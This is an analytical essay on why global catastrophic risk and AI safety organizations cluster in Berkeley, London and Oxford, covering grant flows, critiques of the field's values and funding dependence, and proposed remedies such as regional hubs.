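Money from abroad can fund a group of organizations that then attracts more money, as happened in London. An American donor paid for much of the London group, but its organizations count as British.

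The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that provides workspace and other support for AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy supported it in July 2024 and gave it £1,268,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI*.

A training program, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), came next. Its courses, held at LISA's office, teach programmers the machine-learning skills they need for technical safety jobs. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records that ARENA also got a grant in July 2024, and another of £845,790 in January 2025. People who complete the course have met researchers from other groups in the building and are a short journey from Google DeepMind and the government's AI Security Institute.

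Recruits from abroad then need permission to stay. British employers generally need a sponsor licence from the Home Office to hire skilled workers from abroad. A university or large company will almost certainly have one, but a new charity may not. American rules also favor established employers. Universities and nonprofit research organizations can apply for H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers, outside the yearly limit, while most companies must enter a lottery. It is unclear how many recruits in this field needed a visa, so this is the least certain step.

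Once the trained people have jobs, their employers can apply for larger grants, and some employees leave to start their own groups. These founders will probably stay in the same city, because their colleagues, landlord and visa sponsor are there. The funder also already knows them. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported at least three more organizations in London, including Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations.

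The same process has gone further in Berkeley. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a conference site there, received $1.3 million from the fund in 2025. It also received $1.2 million on behalf of four other projects. FAR.AI, also in Berkeley, received a grant from Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and then $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. Those events give newcomers another reason to visit the city.

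Seven organizations with headquarters in Berkeley received a total of $7.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, more than the $7.2 million received by all the organizations clearly based outside the United States. The seven were the AI Futures Project, MIRI, Lightcone, Palisade Research, FAR.AI, METR and MATS.

Renewals reinforce the pattern, because they go to organizations that already exist. Epoch AI's new grant is more than twice what it received from Coefficient Giving over the previous four years. A funder can quickly spend more by giving larger grants to groups it trusts, but finding new groups takes much more staff time. Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff time is the main limit on its work.

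### Founding and growth in Britain

Britain is the hardest case for any explanation based on American advantages. It has much less private philanthropy than the United States and fewer than a quarter as many think tanks, but the first university institutes dedicated to GCR opened at Oxford and Cambridge.

Neither institute needed much money to begin. In late 2013 FHI had the equivalent of 12 full-time staff, according to GiveWell, while the Cambridge centre had a board, one employee and several applications to academic funders. Both had a founder with an unusual idea, a rich supporter and a university whose name made the idea respectable. The Cambridge founders used their influence and the university's brand to bring in important people, according to GiveWell's notes.

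American founders had the same idea at about the same time but usually started their organizations outside universities. GiveWell named seven organizations that worked on GCR in general. All four American ones (MIRI, GCRI, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and the Lifeboat Foundation) were independent nonprofits, while the two British ones were in universities and the Swedish one was a foundation. Americans may have found it easier to raise money without a university behind them, which would help explain why so few American universities have a dedicated institute.

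Four of the seven organizations on the list were American, or 57%, well below the 75% in the 2013 directory. The list came mainly from conversations with two people, one from FHI and one from GCRI, who may not have known of small groups elsewhere. Even so, the United States had only a modest lead in dedicated organizations before the large grants began.

The countries differed more in what happened afterward. FHI became a large institute only with American grants, and its conflict with Oxford then kept it from spending much of the money. In Berkeley, independent nonprofits could hire and rent offices without a university faculty's approval. Funding had also become riskier for everyone, because more of it came from a single funder, Open Philanthropy. Todd found that this dependence grew after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and its charitable fund disappeared.

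Starting an organization is still cheap by comparison. The Oxford Martin School's early support for FHI averaged a little over £200,000 a year. In 2025 the ILINA Program received a larger sum, not adjusting for inflation, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund: $369,000. A single donor in Brazil, India or Indonesia could therefore probably pay for a first institute, though one as large as the groups in Berkeley would cost much more.

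## Whether the concentration matters

The best-documented harm from concentration is that one decision by a government, university or donor can remove staff or money that much of the field relies on. Critics also argue that concentration lets a narrow group define catastrophe by its own values, helps powerful states extend their control, and leaves other countries without local expertise. There is less evidence for these claims. Concentration also has advantages, especially for work on AI. The proposed remedies have rarely been tried.

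### Whose values define a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small, unrepresentative group has built its own values into the definition of existential risk. They call the group's outlook the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond human biology. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, including for people who do not exist yet. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now.

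Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe shows why this matters, because it includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". Under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject this, but their evidence is indirect. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the public would accept transhumanist ideas.

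Values also affect policy advice. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk this century and recommended research on making advanced AI safe. Cremer and Kemp point out that someone who saw less need for advanced AI might prefer to delay or stop its development.

Cremer and Kemp concede that many moral theories treat human extinction as bad. Their objection is therefore much weaker against work on nuclear war or pandemics, which is what many of the organizations on the lists do. Location is also a poor guide to values. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Kemp was at the Cambridge centre when they released the first version of their critique in 2021. A new institute in Nairobi could easily adopt Bostrom's definition.

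*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 survey of AI researchers, provides some evidence on whether experts from different places disagree. Asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, those who had graduated in Asia gave a median answer of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. But the Asian graduates also gave a higher chance of an extremely good outcome, 15% compared with 10% for North Americans. Estimates of extinction risk differed nearly as much by how much people had thought about extinction, with a median of 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little.

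Surveys that rank risks rarely include enough people from poorer regions to reveal such differences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. Of the 211 whose region is recorded, 167 (79%) were in North America or Europe, three were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were in Africa, which is too few to show whether African experts would set different priorities.

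Cremer and Kemp make a good case against letting one philosophy define the subject, but they do not show that spreading the organizations over more countries would fix that.

### Protecting humanity as a cover for power

*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) examines Nathan Sears's proposal that governments treat the survival of humanity as a security goal. Sears argued that weapons and other technologies can now cause destruction on a planetary scale, but governments still organize protection nation by nation.

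Hobson and Corry draw on securitization theory, which studies how leaders present a problem as a threat to survival to justify measures that normal politics would not allow. They see two dangers in doing this for humanity as a whole. Somebody has to decide what humanity is and what it needs, and that is likely to be the most powerful states. The measures may also have no natural limit, because they respond to risks, which are only possible future harms, rather than to direct and close threats. Hobson and Corry ask whether the result might serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

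The example that worries Cremer and Kemp most is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world". He considered what would be necessary if a new technology let individuals destroy civilization, and described constant surveillance of everyone through wearable cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp note that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that it gave the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons because of the danger of sudden nuclear war. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

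None of these powers came from an organization that works on global catastrophic risk (GCR). The clearest legal result of the field's ideas, the American act of 2022, created no emergency powers. Avoiding the language of global security also has the drawback of leaving dangers to everyone to agencies that each serve one country.

Hobson and Corry make a conceptual argument without new data, and they find Sears's work useful despite their doubts. Their argument is a good reason to examine proposals for surveillance or pre-emptive force closely. It has less to do with where organizations are located. Still, independent groups in more countries could object when the American or British government claimed to act for humanity. Some new groups would probably support their own governments instead. China's AI safety association, for example, exists mainly to represent China abroad.

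### Local knowledge and access to governments

Jehn and colleagues write that many countries lack direct access to GCR expertise because so much of the research takes place in the United States and Britain. Sundaram and Mani think the field is missing perspectives because Asia and Africa lack dedicated institutions.

The best evidence that a local group can reach its government comes from Britain. Beckstead and Ord (2014) were at Oxford when they contributed a chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, to the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser. When Boris Johnson was prime minister, he referred to Ord. But the 2014 report carried a notice that its views were not government policy, so this is evidence of access more than influence.

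New Zealand is the best example of local knowledge. Boyd, Wilson and their colleagues studied the country's food and fuel supply after a distant nuclear war in a level of detail that researchers in Oxford or Berkeley had little reason to attempt. Their influence is harder to see, because the government's draft briefing still left out nuclear war two years after their long study.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales combined local and outside knowledge when it wrote its food plan for Argentina with ALLFED. A partnership like this may be cheaper than building every kind of expertise in every country. It is unclear whether Argentina's government has used the plan.

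A local organization also removes only one of several obstacles. According to Jehn and colleagues, governments seldom make catastrophic risks a high priority, and most agencies deal with one hazard each. Local groups study questions that others overlook, but none of these cases clearly shows a local group changing national policy.

### Dependence on one government or funder

Several sudden losses have already happened. American cuts in 2025 removed most of the USAID staff who supported outbreak responses abroad. Oxford closed FHI, the collapse of FTX ended a major charitable fund, and ALLFED halved its budget after one funder reduced its support.

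Concentrated funding makes it more likely that many groups lose their money at once. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of losing their main funder in a given year. On average one group loses its funder, whether the ten share a single funder or have separate ones. But the chance that all ten lose their funding in the same year is 10% with a single funder and one in ten billion with separate funders that act independently. The difference matters because people who lose their jobs at one group can often move to another, but only if the others still have money.

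Dependence can also make people cautious. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp lost friends and collaborators in disputes over their critique, including over whether funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. Her account is evidence that people feared losing funding, but not that funders retaliated. Beard and Levy, in *Study on Diversity and Inclusion in Existential Risk Studies*, found that some researchers struggled to get funding or had become unwilling to ask certain bodies for it. According to the Cambridge centre, the study consisted of a survey and only a dozen interviews, so it is hard to tell how common these problems are.

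Opening offices in more countries would not solve the problem if the same donor paid for them all. Several London groups already depend on American money. Geographic concentration can also soften the loss of a single organization. When FHI closed, for example, Ord could move to another institute in Oxford. The evidence is therefore stronger for finding more funders, preferably in several countries, than for opening more offices.

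### The case for concentration

Researchers learn a lot from being near one another. Shared offices, such as the London Initiative for Safe AI, also bring trainees together with possible employers. Researchers in the field share much of their work informally before they publish it, if they publish it at all, so a newcomer in Lima may not know about a draft that someone in Berkeley can discuss with its author in person.

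Nobody seems to have measured how much better researchers in these clusters perform than researchers elsewhere. ALLFED is a counterexample, because its remote team includes some of the field's most prolific authors. But remote work may suit ALLFED's studies of food supply better than research on unreleased AI models.

It also makes sense to work where the dangerous decisions are made. Several of the leading AI companies are in California, and the American government controls one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. A researcher in Washington can do more to prevent the use of those weapons than one in Wellington, because the researcher in Washington can brief the officials responsible for them. This justifies a large American presence, but by the same reasoning there should also be strong groups in Russia, China, India and Pakistan, where GCR organizations are scarce. However, independent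 organizations could not operate freely in some of these countries.

Small offices can be wasteful too. Suppose every office needs two people for management, accounts and fundraising. Twenty people in one office would include 18 researchers, but if they were split among five offices, only 10 would be researchers. Real overheads can be higher, as the Cambridge centre's staff list shows. Lower salaries and rents outside California and London would offset some of the waste.

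Even some supporters of a more diverse field accept that it would have drawbacks. Eighteen researchers signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* after a workshop that FHI and the Cambridge centre held in May 2023. They wanted more opportunities for people outside the United States and northern Europe, and less control by a few funders. They conceded that these changes would take time and money, create more conflict and make it harder to agree quickly on priorities. They thought the changes were still worthwhile because the evidence about existential risk is too sparse to justify relying on one approach.

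Critics replied online that the statement was too vague about which views were missing. One argued that such appeals usually favor left-wing environmentalism over a real range of opinion. The list of signatories also illustrates how hard the problem is, since nine of the 18 gave affiliations at British universities and only one, from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, worked for a group that focuses mainly on another part of the world.

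Cremer and Kemp cite theoretical work by Hong and Page, who found that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group whose members are individually better. The result concerns different ways of thinking, which need not follow nationality, and it comes from mathematics and simulations, not from a study of GCR researchers. For technical AI safety, where access to companies and colleagues matters most, the benefits of concentration probably outweigh any loss of diversity. Those benefits are much weaker for work on food supply or disaster response, which depends on local farms, ports and ministries.

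### Proposed remedies

Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022), in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, ask how diverse the field is and how greater diversity could help it, but say they do not have definitive answers. Jehn and colleagues propose conferences in more places, regional research hubs, dedicated funding for researchers outside the most active countries, and a journal free for both readers and authors. They do not estimate the costs.

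The table gives the closest trial of each main proposal and of an additional one from Cremer and Kemp, who want ordinary citizens to discuss policies on extreme risks before governments adopt them. A dash marks something that could not be established.

| Proposal | Closest trial | Known cost | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences in more countries | Pugwash conferences | – | National groups became hosts |
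| Regional hubs and funding | Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, ILINA Program | $369,000 for ILINA from one fund in 2025 | Food plan for Argentina, training for African researchers |
| Network of researchers and officials | Cambridge centre and Simon Institute | – | – |
| Free journal for the field | None known | – | – |
| Citizens' assemblies | Assemblies on climate change | – | Recommendations for wide-ranging policy changes |

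Conferences are probably the easiest to organize. The field's regular ones, such as those at Stanford and Cambridge, are almost all in the United States or Britain, which makes them hard for many people to attend. Scientists have moved a conference on global dangers from country to country before, when national groups came to host the Pugwash meetings (Sundaram 2023). But a meeting lasts only a few days, and India remained outside the international network of AI safety institutes after hosting its 2026 summit.

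A journal dedicated to global catastrophic risk might help less. Jehn and colleagues admit that the field may be too small for one and that publishing in other fields' journals could build more connections. An English-language journal would also do little for researchers who write in Spanish or Chinese.

Some changes require no new organizations. Cremer and Kemp suggest separating the study of how people could die out from the question of which futures are desirable. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) comes close by focusing on what could kill everyone and how likely it is. This approach makes the research useful to people with different values, but gives them no say over which risks receive money.

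Regional hubs would address more of the problems, because they could train people, work in local languages and talk to ministries for years. A funder could test them by giving similar grants to new groups in Nairobi, Jakarta and Berkeley. After five years it could check which groups had survived, found other donors and produced work that a government used. The grants would need to cover several years from the start, since a group that spends its first year raising money for its second will have little time for its actual work.
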